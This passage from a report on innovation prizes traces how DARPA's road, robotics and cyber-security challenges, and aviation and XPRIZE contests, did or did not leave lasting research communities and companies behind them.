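Team DAD, led by David Hall of the loudspeaker company Velodyne, stopped after 26 miles in 2005, but its sensor design later became the industry standard. The sensor was a rotating unit with 64 lasers at different angles. It produced a three-dimensional picture of everything around the car many times a second, whereas Stanley's scanners covered only the area ahead. Velodyne turned the design into a product that cost about $75,000 by 2007.

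The Urban Challenge required cars to deal with other traffic. NREC's *Urban Challenge*, a page from the Carnegie Mellon engineering centre that worked on the car Boss, lists what this involved: detection and tracking of moving obstacles, separate path planners for tasks such as parking, overtaking and crossing junctions, and a route planner that could handle changing conditions. To cross a junction, a car had to determine which vehicles had arrived before it, estimate the others' speed and decide whether the gap was long enough. During the race, Boss got out of a traffic jam by making a three-point turn by itself.

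Dickmanns's cars had already tracked traffic in 1994, but on motorways, where all vehicles go the same way, and with a person in the driver's seat approving each lane change. The cars in the 2007 DARPA race had no one inside and had to handle junctions, parking and oncoming vehicles.

### Papers, tools, firms and people

The National Research Council had worried that contestants would share less than grant holders do. DARPA addressed this by requiring every team in 2005 to write a technical paper, and it published them all. The Journal of Field Robotics later published special issues on both the 2005 race and the Urban Challenge. MIT's team also released the software that passed messages between its car's programs, along with recorded sensor data from the race. A research student in 2009 could therefore start from the best teams' methods without knowing anyone on them.

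The sensor business also grew well beyond its first firm. Velodyne merged with a rival, Ouster, in 2023, but by then competition had brought in many other suppliers. Buntz puts the price of a lidar in 2025 in the low hundreds of dollars. Much of the drop in price came from better manufacturing and demand from carmakers. The races contributed an early lidar design, and the teams were some of its first customers.

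The races' clearest legacy is the people who competed in them. In 2009 Google co-founder Larry Page asked Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, to start a self-driving car project. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first hires were all Urban Challenge veterans: Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov. Urmson had led the rival Carnegie Mellon team. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and a year later at least eight veterans of the races still worked there.

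Others started firms. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) lists eleven companies with a founder or early leader from the races, counting Waymo. Four of them have since gone:

- Caterpillar bought Marble, which made delivery robots, in 2020.
- Magna, a car-parts maker, took over the staff and technology of the shuttle company Optimus Ride in 2022.
- Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.
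- General Motors ended the robotaxi work of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, about a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

At most seven of the eleven therefore survive in 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro, Torc, Vantage Robotics, Waymo and Zoox. Vantage makes camera drones, so only six work on driving. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Zoox to Amazon and Torc to Daimler's truck business. This is a respectable survival rate for start-ups, but the magazine chose firms that were prominent twelve years after the last race, so it would have missed a company that a losing team founded in 2006 and closed in 2009.

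Torc is an example of a small entrant that kept going. It was a new company of recent graduates when it joined Virginia Tech's team. By its own account, it began working for the Department of Defense immediately after the race and later worked for Caterpillar and Daimler, and several members of the original team were still at the company fourteen years later.

Commercial success also made the community less open. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of taking trade secrets, and veterans of the races were competing for staff and investors. Jesse Levinson, who was on Stanford's team and later co-founded Zoox, described relations as still "pretty friendly". But engineers at these companies could not publish as freely as the teams had in 2005.

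### Between the last race and Google's money

A little over a year passed between the Urban Challenge and Google's project, and sponsors were hard to find in that time. Carmakers were cutting research, and General Motors, the winning team's main corporate backer, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. Most of the leading competitors had university posts, so they could wait for new sponsors, and Torc had its defence work. DARPA had moved on to other subjects and held no fourth race to keep the remaining teams together.

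Google arrived soon enough after the DARPA races that the research community hardly had to survive without a wealthy funder. If Google had arrived in 2013 instead, some of the students would have graduated and taken other jobs, and the teams would have dispersed, as most of the 2004 applicants already had. The field's survival in its American form therefore owes a good deal to one company having cash and an interested founder at the right time.

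That interest was partly tied to the races. Page flew in to watch the 2007 final, and he had got to know Thrun. Tony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, said afterwards that "the Google people came in with the money" once the race had shown that autonomous driving was possible. The race impressed carmakers too. Alexander Mankowsky, a futurist at Daimler, told Fortune (2015) that the first inspiration for Mercedes's F 015, a self-driving concept car, came from watching the Urban Challenge. Daimler had ended its partnership with Dickmanns about a decade earlier.

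### Did the races found the field, revive it or sort its talent?

Research on autonomous driving began before the DARPA races. Nine years before the first race, a university's car had driven itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark, and the field already had an annual symposium. *Autonomous vehicle technology*, a 2014 guide for policymakers from the research organisation RAND, divides the history into foundational research, followed by the Grand Challenges and then commercial development.

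The idea that the races mainly sorted talent is more plausible. Carnegie Mellon had the best vehicle in 2004, took second and third place in 2005 and won in 2007. Anybody who followed robotics in 2003 could have named it as a leading group, so on this view DARPA spent a lot of money confirming what they already knew. The races were still useful to an outsider such as Page, who needed to know which engineers could make a complete car work. A ranking from a public test is easier to trust than a list of publications.

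But sorting doesn't explain Stanford, whose team formed in July 2004 to enter the race and beat a university with two decades of experience. Virginia Tech and Torc were not obvious choices either. The contest drew capable people from other work, and some of them stayed. It also renewed interest in building whole autonomous vehicles at a time when the Department of Transportation had settled for collision warnings. The races are best described as having revived the field, at least in the United States, and they count as having enlarged an existing field under the test in this report's first section.

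It is much harder to say how much time the races saved. Larry Burns, who was General Motors's head of research during the Urban Challenge, thinks that Google's founders "pulled this industry forward by at least a decade", because car executives at the time expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. Burns was well placed to know what the executives thought, but he was a consultant to Waymo when he said this, and he was crediting Google more than DARPA. Forecasts are also an unreliable baseline. In 1995 Pomerleau and his colleagues said that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, or between 2005 and 2015. By that forecast the technology was late, even though it came well before the executives expected it.

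Counting papers or patents before and after 2004 would not isolate the races' effect either. Google's investment raised the numbers from 2009, and deep learning raised them further from about 2012. Deep learning is a method of training large neural networks, and it made cameras far better at recognising objects. Sigurdson's comparison of entrants with similar researchers who stayed out is sounder, because these outside changes affected both groups. DARPA conceded in its 2014 retrospective that the races' effects are not easy to quantify. Its earlier evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as graduate-school applicants who mentioned the race and new inventors who sent in proposals.

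Without the races, autonomous driving would probably have developed more slowly, along the path carmakers were already on. Pomerleau and Jochem had a company that marketed lane-departure warnings for lorries, and Daimler was developing driver assistance. Such systems would have kept improving, and cheaper sensors and deep learning would eventually have made full autonomy attractive to somebody. But it is hard to see who would have paid for it in 2009, or where they would have found a ready-made team.

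The races produced modest results for DARPA's own purpose. The armed forces fell far short of having a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Oshkosh developed its TerraMax system for the Marine Corps, and Torc worked on smaller military vehicles. But although the community grew out of a plan to protect supply convoys, most of its members went to work on taxis and commercial freight.

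### Driverless services by 2025

Waymo's cars carry passengers on public streets with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025 the company provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, by Buntz's account. It had also begun offering driverless rides in Atlanta through Uber. Competitors that had no team in the races have also entered the field, which is good evidence that it no longer depends on DARPA's alumni. The Chinese company Baidu had provided more than 11 million rides by 2025, and Tesla began a small pilot in Austin that June.

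Buntz reports that by June 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles with no human driver. By the company's own figures, they had 79% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than its benchmarks for human drivers.

Getting this far took longer than some of the veterans had expected. Urmson was taking reporters on demonstration drives at Google in 2010, and was known for predicting that self-driving cars would arrive before his son got a driving licence. By 2017 his son was 14 and Urmson was still working on the problem. He told New Equipment Digest that it was comparatively easy to make a car that mostly works, but really hard to make one that works all the time and in all the conditions it has to face.

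## Case history: DARPA's later challenges in robotics and software security

After its third and last road race, DARPA ran four more large contests between 2012 and 2025, two for robots and two for software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. It again supported many teams in advance and held public finals, so differences in what remained afterwards probably have more to do with the fields than with the sponsor.

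| | Robotics Challenge | Subterranean Challenge | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 2015 | 2021 | 2016 | 2025 |
| Task | Eight disaster-response jobs in an hour | Find objects in tunnels and caves | Find and repair flaws in purpose-built programs | Find and repair flaws in widely used programs |
| Finalists | 23 | 8 with physical robots | 7 | 7 |
| Support before the final | Contracts and borrowed robots | Contracts for some teams | $750,000 per finalist | $1 million each for seven small firms, then $2 million per finalist |
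| Prizes at the final | $3.5 million | $5 million | $3.75 million | $8.5 million |

### Rescue robots and today's humanoids

DARPA began the Robotics Challenge in 2012 because robots could do little to help at the Fukushima nuclear plant the year before, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. Tasks in the final included driving a vehicle, climbing out of it and cutting a hole in a wall. DVIDS's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) adds that the robots carried their own power and that their communications were severely degraded, as they might be in a real disaster.

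KAIST, a South Korean university, won $2 million with DRC-HUBO, a humanoid with wheels on its knees, which finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC Robotics of Florida took six minutes longer and won $1 million. The remaining $500,000 went to CHIMP, a four-limbed robot whose best run lasted just over 55 minutes, as Carnegie Mellon University (2015) reported.

Few university groups could afford a humanoid robot, so DARPA paid Boston Dynamics to build one, Atlas. DARPA lent Atlas robots to the teams that had written the best software in a simulated round in 2013. Other teams had contracts to build their own robots.

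For a while, Google seemed likely to take up this work as it had taken up driverless cars after the road races, and it got involved sooner. By the end of 2013 it had bought both Boston Dynamics and Schaft, a Japanese company whose robot scored highest in that December's trials. Google then withdrew Schaft from the contest. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed Schaft the following year.

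Some of today's humanoid firms have ties to the contest. The winning team included researchers from Rainbow, the KAIST spin-off that built its robots (KAIST, 2015). Samsung later became Rainbow's largest shareholder. Boston Dynamics, now controlled by Hyundai, kept developing Atlas. Jerry Pratt, a leader of the IHMC team, joined the humanoid start-up Figure as chief technology officer in 2022. But Rainbow and Boston Dynamics existed before the contest, and Figure was founded seven years after it.

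The boom in humanoids that began around 2021 also had other causes. Electric motors and batteries had become cheaper, engineers could train neural networks to control movement in simulation, and carmakers and investors wanted machines for factory work. Tesla, which announced its humanoid in 2021, had never entered DARPA's contest. Even Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in 2024 and replaced it with an electric robot. The contest trained some of the people who later built humanoids, but the new methods and money explain the timing of the boom much better than a prize awarded in 2015 does. At most, the Robotics Challenge enlarged an existing field, which then had several lean years before investors returned.

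### Searching underground

In the Subterranean Challenge, robots had to explore unfamiliar tunnels and caves, some full of smoke, and report the locations of certain objects. DARPA ran two competitions in parallel, one with physical robots and one in which teams wrote software for simulated robots. The simulated competition let people take part without buying a robot. Some teams in the physical competition had DARPA contracts, and others funded themselves.

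The top prizes were $2 million for physical robots and $750,000 for simulated ones, according to DARPA (2021), and the final in Louisville, Kentucky, drew entrants from eleven countries. Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that CERBERUS and a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, each found 23 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS won because it had reported its last find slightly earlier. The CSIRO-led team, which had nearly 30 people, received $1 million for second place, according to InnovationAus' *Tiebreaker*.

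CERBERUS relied mainly on four ANYmals, four-legged robots that the Swiss company ANYbotics sells for inspecting industrial plants. Emesent, a CSIRO spin-off that worked with the Australian team, sells mapping equipment to mines. Both firms had commercial customers with underground or enclosed sites to inspect, while there was no comparable market for rescue humanoids. But ANYbotics was already in business when the contest began, so its survival is only weak evidence that the prize made a difference.

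The winners also published their methods. *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA subterranean challenge* describes how a single human supervisor directed the whole group of robots, and gives lessons for other researchers. Such papers are useful to anyone whose robots must navigate without satellite signals. That group is much larger than the people who search caves, and the contest probably influenced it most. The five-year mark passed in September 2026, and entrants most likely carried their skills into neighbouring work on inspection, mining and mobile robots.

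### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Security researchers look for software flaws that an attacker could use and write patches to correct them. In August 2016, seven computers did both without human help in a DARPA tournament. They played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to the archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million although it crashed more than halfway through. Linux Today's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* lists second and third prizes of $1 million and $750,000.

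DARPA had written a small operating system for the 2016 contest, which made matches safe and easy to score. But nobody used that operating system for anything else, so the entries needed a lot more work before they could protect ordinary computers. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the later AI Cyber Challenge, calls the contest a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture".

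ForAllSecure did that extra work, turning Mayhem into a commercial product, and in 2020 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $45 million. However, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) traces the team to more than a decade of work at Carnegie Mellon before the contest.

Some of the contest's competitors also kept working on software security. Three of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge came from groups that had entered the first contest: Shellphish, Trail of Bits and SIFT, the company behind the team Lacrosse. Shellphish, a university team, came third in 2016 and released its system as open source. It reached the final again nine years later, using methods that grew out of research at the ACTION AI Institute, a federally funded university centre.

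This is better continuity than the 2004 road race achieved among its applicants over a single year, though security researchers had jobs in the field regardless of the challenge. The largest advance in automated testing after 2016 was Google's OSS-Fuzz, which came from outside the challenge. This free service runs open-source programs on unusual inputs to find crashes. Google started it in December 2016 in response to a notorious flaw discovered in 2014.

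### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023, after large language models had become good at reading and writing code. This time it used real open-source programs and the OSS-Fuzz format, so a system that worked in the final could in principle work on more than a thousand other projects.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also spread its money widely. In March 2024, seven small businesses, including Trail of Bits, received $1 million each to build a system (Trail of Bits, 2024). Five months later, the top seven of 42 teams in the semifinal won $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). DARPA had thus committed $21 million, about 70% of the $29.5 million total, before the final began. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models.

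Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyze the final at length in *SoK*. The systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. A correct patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw at most two, because a patch saves a programmer more time. Team Atlanta, a team from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million with almost 80% more points than second-placed Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, since several rival systems broke down partway through.

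In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws. The teams together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws.

Counts of the real flaws differ. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11, on the day of the result. After further analysis, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27 that engineers could reproduce. Woeste works for the non-profit that reported the flaws to the affected projects, and explains that some of the 27 were not security problems by the projects' own standards. One was already known but unfixed.

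### Open code that few people could run

The AI Cyber Challenge required every finalist to release its system as open source. Four did so on the day of the result, and the others followed. An archive of the competition links to all the systems. The open-source requirement went further than the practice in DARPA's earlier road races, where teams published papers but most kept their code private.

The rule did not make the systems usable. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven more than six months after the final and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each system depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning entry needed more than 20 virtual machines. The teams had also built each system as a single block, so other researchers could not combine the best bug-finder from one with the best patcher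 from another.

Two months later, and nine months after the contest, Chin (2026) reported in the talk *OSS-CRS: Bug-Finding and Remediation for the LLM era* that two of the seven systems' code repositories were active, three had no activity and two were archived, which usually means that the owners have stopped accepting changes. By then Trail of Bits had made a version of its system that runs on a laptop and promised to maintain it, according to OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 3* (2026).

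Members of Team Atlanta responded to the problem with a shared framework, also called OSS-CRS, that runs parts of different systems on an ordinary computer. In April 2026 the framework moved to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By August it included components from every finalist (USENIX 2026). The original entries were mostly dormant, but some of their methods were still in use in the framework, which now had a permanent host.

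Rivals had also begun to work together. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues has authors from three finalist teams and from a company that helped run the contest. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the paper was a runner-up for an award at a leading security conference. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) introduces a public ranking of language models, which the fourth-placed team built from the contest data. OpenSSF also set up an interest group for the subject that is open to people who never competed.

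### Money after the final

DARPA and its partner agency for health research set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and collected $830,000. The payments gave finalists a reason to adapt their entries while they still had the staff. The road racers had received nothing similar after 2007.

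Some teams continued without the bonus. The fourth-placed team has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, by Woeste's count, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them. Theori, which came third, sells its system as Xint. Trail of Bits decided not to sell its own, but works with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices.

The buyers DARPA most wanted have been slow to sign up. The contest was meant to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities, but Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it. Some organisations did not see how the system would fit their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use it. In September 2026 DARPA chose Xint to examine military messaging apps, according to the company announcement *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in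 Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). The contract keeps the work going, but it is weaker evidence of independence from DARPA than one from a new customer would be.

Meanwhile, the wider field has grown far beyond the finalists. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, had handled over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches by June. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which the company's own system found and generated patches for 948 flaws in Linux, at a cost of $1.2 million.

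DARPA deserves only part of the credit for this activity, because better language models made it possible and the companies that train them had strong reasons to try them on software security. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the contest's systems were not far ahead of ordinary methods. In laboratory conditions, standard testing tools found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a general coding assistant, Claude Code, correctly patched 33. But the AI companies supported the contest from early on and saw its results, so they may have learned from it. In three or four years it will be hard to distinguish a community that the prize created from one that would have formed around the models anyway.

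### Why the outcomes differed

Equipment cost is the most obvious difference between robots and software, but it only partly explains which research communities lasted. The Cyber Grand Challenge needed no vehicles or hydraulic limbs, yet it left behind one notable company and some returning teams. The driverless car field grew enormously even though the cars were expensive. High costs matter more for newcomers. A student who wanted to follow up the Robotics Challenge in 2016 needed access to a humanoid robot, and one who wanted to follow up the AI Cyber Challenge in late 2025 needed a copy of a cloud system that no longer existed.

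Standard software better explains the contrast between the two security contests. The first used an operating system found nowhere else, while the second used programs and a testing format that thousands of programmers already knew, so finalists could start finding flaws in real products within months. The same lesson applies to the released systems, which had open code but a set-up specific to the contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a category with limited computing resources, which would push teams to build systems that others have the means to run.

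Having ready buyers probably matters most to whether a research community lasts. Companies already paid bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a single software flaw, and the finalists' systems cost an average of about $152 per task. Mines and industrial plants already paid for inspection. But few organisations had a budget for a rescue robot, especially one that took 44 minutes to complete eight simple tasks.

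Google's brief ownership of two humanoid companies shows that a team still needs a market for its product after a rich company buys it. Google's patience made a difference with the driverless car, which was also years from sale in 2009. But the car had an obvious mass market if it ever worked, and by 2009 the entrants had already shown it dealing with traffic. The humanoids of 2015 could turn a valve or climb stairs under supervision, usually slowly and with a fair number of falls.

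Timing is the hardest of the four explanations to separate from the others. The AI Cyber Challenge took place just as language models became capable of the task, which helped the entrants and attracted buyers. The Robotics Challenge came several years before the methods that now control humanoids, so its teams had to find other work in the meantime or owners willing to wait a long time.

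## Case histories: aviation prizes, the XPRIZEs and the new Longitude Prizes

Whether buyers were ready seems to explain much of the difference between DARPA's later contests. Privately sponsored prizes offer more tests of this, because their goals ranged from ones an industry already wanted to ones hardly anybody would pay for. Two aviation prizes are close to those extremes.

### The Orteig and Kremer prizes

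In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Six men died attempting the flight or preparing for it before Charles Lindbergh landed in Paris in May 1927. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and 173,000 in 1929, and admirers of the prize often credit Lindbergh with the increase.

Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, give war and government money most of the credit for the industry's growth. The First World War left behind better designs, trained pilots and cheap surplus aircraft. European governments then subsidised national airlines. In America the airmail service required a national network of airports, and from 1925 the government paid private companies to carry the mail. Lindbergh flew for one of them. Two rival crews crossed the Atlantic within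 six weeks of his flight, so several teams were capable of it by then, though the prize had helped attract them too. Lindbergh's fame brought aviation a lot of publicity, and he later surveyed routes for airlines, but the industry already had sponsors who would have kept it growing without Orteig's prize.

Earlier aviation prizes may have done more to bring people together. Before the war, sponsors offered awards for steadily harder flights, and Davis and Davis found that contestants watched each other's machines and borrowed ideas. The Wright brothers, who had flown in 1903, before the major prizes for powered flight existed, stayed out of contests for years because they feared being copied. They later sued their rivals over patents.

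In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure-of-eight course, though no industry was waiting for such an aircraft. The prize had reached £50,000 by the time the American engineer Paul MacCready won it in 1977. MacCready realised that a very light aircraft with a very large wing could fly slowly enough for a cyclist to power it. His Gossamer Condor weighed 70 pounds and had a wingspan of about 30 metres. It only had to survive one flight, so he could ignore the usual safety margins. Two years later a modified version crossed the English Channel in 2 hours and 49 minutes and won another £100,000. The chemical company DuPont paid for that attempt and had its name on the side of the aircraft.

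Human-powered aircraft had no commercial use, so MacCready applied what he had learned to other machines that had to fly or drive on very little power. He built solar-powered aeroplanes and worked with General Motors (GM) on the Impact, an electric car which GM showed in 1990. His company, AeroVironment, later became a large maker of small military drones. In 1984, MIT students won a Kremer prize for speed. Their leader, John Langford, later founded Aurora Flight Sciences, a drone company that Boeing bought in 2017.

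Human-powered flight is still a small amateur sport, with an annual student contest in Japan and the Icarus Cup in Britain. Newcomers join, but there is little money in it. The Kremer prizes therefore mostly fit the outcome in which entrants take their skills to a neighbouring subject.

There is nonetheless better evidence that the Kremer prize had an effect than that Orteig's did. MacCready had guaranteed a relative's business loan and owed $100,000 when the business failed. By his own account, he had no interest in the prize until he noticed that it was worth about as much as the debt. This is unusually direct testimony that the money motivated at least one contestant, although he had founded AeroVironment six years before he won.

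### The Ansari XPRIZE and NASA's lunar landers

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis modelled the Ansari XPRIZE on Orteig's prize. In 1996 the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit he had set up, announced the $10 million prize for private spaceflight. Scaled Composites, a Californian aircraft designer, won it in October 2004. In *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (2011), the innovation researcher Luciano Kay used documents, questionnaires and interviews to study this contest and NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge.

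The Ansari contest drew 26 teams from seven countries. According to Challenge Works' summary of Kay's research, 18 of them were "unconventional", meaning their members did not normally work on the technology. This was partly deliberate. A manager of the prize told Kay that the purse was meant to be large enough to interest enthusiasts but too small to attract the big aerospace companies. Entrants wanted publicity, credibility and a chance at future business, and many cared more about these than the cash.

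The XPRIZE Foundation estimated that the teams together spent more than $100 million. Scaled Composites alone spent about $30 million, so it lost money on the prize. But it soon had a $250 million contract from Virgin Galactic for a fleet of passenger craft. Kay reports that only three of the 26 teams made any kind of test flight, and only the winner attempted the prize.

Virgin Galactic flew its first commercial mission in 2023, much later than its customers had expected, after one of its craft broke up in 2014 and killed a pilot. It stopped flying in 2024 while it built a new model. By then Blue Origin, which had not competed for the Ansari prize, was also taking passengers to the edge of space. The much larger business of launching satellites and carrying cargo for NASA grew up around companies such as SpaceX, which had not competed either. The prize showed investors and regulators that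 private spaceflight was possible, but it is hard to find a research community that descends from its 26 teams.

NASA's lander contest was smaller and ran every year from 2006 to 2009. Teams had to fly a rocket that took off and landed vertically, as a craft would on the Moon. Four teams entered in the first year, eight in the second, nine in the third and three in the last. There were only twelve different teams, so each entered twice on average. This is much better retention than DARPA had after its first road race, and it supports the idea that repeated rounds give losing entrants a reason to come back.

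Many of the lander teams were small groups with backgrounds in other fields, especially software. Kay cites an estimate that they spent $20 million and 100,000 hours, well above NASA's count. Masten Space Systems spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million. In 2010 NASA gave Masten and the other winner, Armadillo Aerospace, contracts worth $475,000 for test flights.

Armadillo suspended its work in 2013. Masten won a NASA contract worth about $76 million to deliver instruments to the Moon, but went bankrupt in 2022 before it could fly the mission. Astrobotic, a Pittsburgh company that had entered the next lunar XPRIZE, bought what was left. So some of the machines and people from the contest were still at work thirteen years after it ended, even though both winning companies had failed.

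Kay concluded that the Ansari prize had accelerated work already under way, whereas the lander contest had started work in a narrow field where nobody was active. The evidence came largely from people involved in the contests, who could describe why they entered but could only guess what they would have done without the prizes. Kay had also chosen prizes that were widely considered successful. Nine years later, in *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?*, Kay (2020) wrote that little was known about when to use prizes. Kay noted that they had helped space technology, but that cancer research or climate change might need a different kind of prize or none.

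### The Google Lunar XPRIZE

In 2007 Google offered $30 million in prizes for privately funded teams to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. About thirty teams entered. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times and paid five teams a total of $5.25 million in 2015 for progress on landing, movement and cameras. In January 2018 it announced that no team would launch by the final deadline in March, and the main prize went unclaimed.

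Three of the entrants later launched landers.

| Entrant | Missions | Result | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceIL, Israel | 2019 | Crashed on the Moon | Private donors, led by the businessman Morris Kahn |
| ispace, Japan | 2023 and 2025 | Both crashed on the Moon | Investors, corporate partners and, from 2023, public shareholders |
| Astrobotic, United States | 2024 | Leaked fuel and never attempted a landing | A NASA contract worth about $108 million, and other customers |

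None of the three had landed safely by the end of 2025, but all had raised far more than the prize would have paid. SpaceIL's mission cost about $100 million, five times the $20 million grand prize.

NASA became the most important follow-on funder. In November 2018, ten months after XPRIZE concluded that no team would win, the agency named nine companies that could bid to carry its instruments to the Moon. Five of them had a direct link to a lunar prize. Astrobotic and Moon Express had been entrants, two others were working with ispace and the Indian entrant TeamIndus, and Masten had come from the earlier lander contest.

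Several of these companies soon dropped out. Moon Express never flew, and TeamIndus's American partner gave up its contract in 2019. PTScientists, a German entrant that had won progress prizes, filed for insolvency the same year. Two companies that had never competed for the prize made the first private landings. Intuitive Machines landed in February 2024, although its craft tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed upright in March 2025.

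This contest left behind more of a community than most XPRIZEs that had a winner. More than five years later, some entrants were still building landers, other companies had joined them, and governments and investors were funding the work. Hardly any private companies had been working on lunar landers in 2007, so it is reasonable to credit the prize with helping to found the field. But NASA wanted cheaper deliveries to the Moon for its own reasons, and the success of Intuitive Machines and Firefly suggests that its contracts would have attracted capable companies without the prize. The prize's main contribution was probably that several teams had designs and staff ready when NASA started buying deliveries.

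### Genomes, medical scanners and efficient cars

XPRIZE cancelled its genomics contest in August 2013, a few weeks before teams were due to start. It had replaced the original target with a harder one of 100 genomes at $1,000 each within 30 days, and only two teams had signed up. Diamandis explained that companies could already sequence a genome for less than $5,000 and were improving quickly without help. The technology flourished although XPRIZE never paid anyone and most of the leading companies had not entered. This is a rare case where observers could see fairly clearly how a field develops without much influence from a prize.

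The Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE, named after a medical scanner in *Star Trek*, began in 2012 with a $10 million purse. Teams had to build a portable device that people could use at home to check themselves for thirteen medical conditions. About 300 teams expressed interest. When the contest ended in 2017, no device had met all the requirements, so XPRIZE reduced the awards. Final Frontier Medical Devices, a team run by an emergency doctor in Pennsylvania with family and friends, received $2.6 million, and a team from Taiwan received $1 million.

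Medical regulation was a serious obstacle for Tricorder teams. Scanadu, an early finalist, had sold a health scanner to thousands of backers through crowdfunding, but it switched the devices off in 2017 because American regulators had not approved them for sale. Another finalist, Cloud DX of Canada, moved into remote patient monitoring, an easier business because hospitals already paid for it, and later listed on a stock exchange. Entrants seem to have taken their skills mostly into related work like this, and no lasting community formed around the all-in-one home scanner.

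The Progressive Insurance Automotive XPRIZE offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that companies could realistically manufacture. A group led by Fiona Murray of MIT followed the contest as it ran, and MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) describes their findings. At the start, 111 teams entered 136 vehicles. The teams included start-ups, university groups, families, racing enthusiasts and high-school students. Most of their funding came from team members, friends and relatives. Three teams each spent more than they could have won, and many teams told the researchers that winning was not a significant motive.

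Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, compared the contest with economic theory and with the claims of prize advocates. They found three differences:

- The goal was much harder to specify than theory assumes. Challenge Works gives the example that fuel economy is easy to measure, but whether people would want to buy the car is not.
- Entrants kept their patents and competed for publicity and experience as well as cash, whereas simple models assume that the prize money is the whole reward.
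- Running the contest was a large job that most writing on prizes overlooked. The organisers had to split the contest into two divisions and add two races after teams had already committed themselves.

All this took staff and money. Murray told MIT News that governments recognise the cost of running a grant system but "think that prizes come for free". DARPA's 2005 road race had cost far more to run than it paid out in prizes. Murray's study explains well how such a contest works, but it ended too early to show what happened to the entrants afterwards.

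Bhushan's MIT master's thesis, *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes*, reports a 2010 survey of teams that had dropped out of the contest. They had seen it as a way to raise money for their projects and left when they couldn't raise enough. They still liked the idea of prizes but thought this one could have been better. The National Research Council had worried that prizes would put off people without spare money, and some of these teams may have been able to do the work.

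The three winners, Edison2, Li-ion Motors and X-Tracer, shared the money in September 2010. None brought its winning design to the mass market. That December, Nissan began selling the Leaf, an electric car that American regulators rated at the equivalent of 99 miles per gallon. Large carmakers were therefore close to the prize's target, and they had factories and dealers that the winners lacked. Aptera, a losing finalist, closed in 2011, but its founders revived it in 2019 and were still trying to put a car into production at the end of 2025.

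A refrigerator contest in the 1990s had ended similarly. American electricity companies offered $30 million for a highly efficient model, and paid the winner, Whirlpool, only as the refrigerators sold. Davis and Davis recount that energy prices fell, sales were about a third below target, and Whirlpool stopped making the model early. But three other manufacturers began making efficient refrigerators too. The manufacturers already had customers, so even a disappointing product could influence the industry, whereas the small car teams had much less chance of doing so.

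### XPRIZE Carbon Removal

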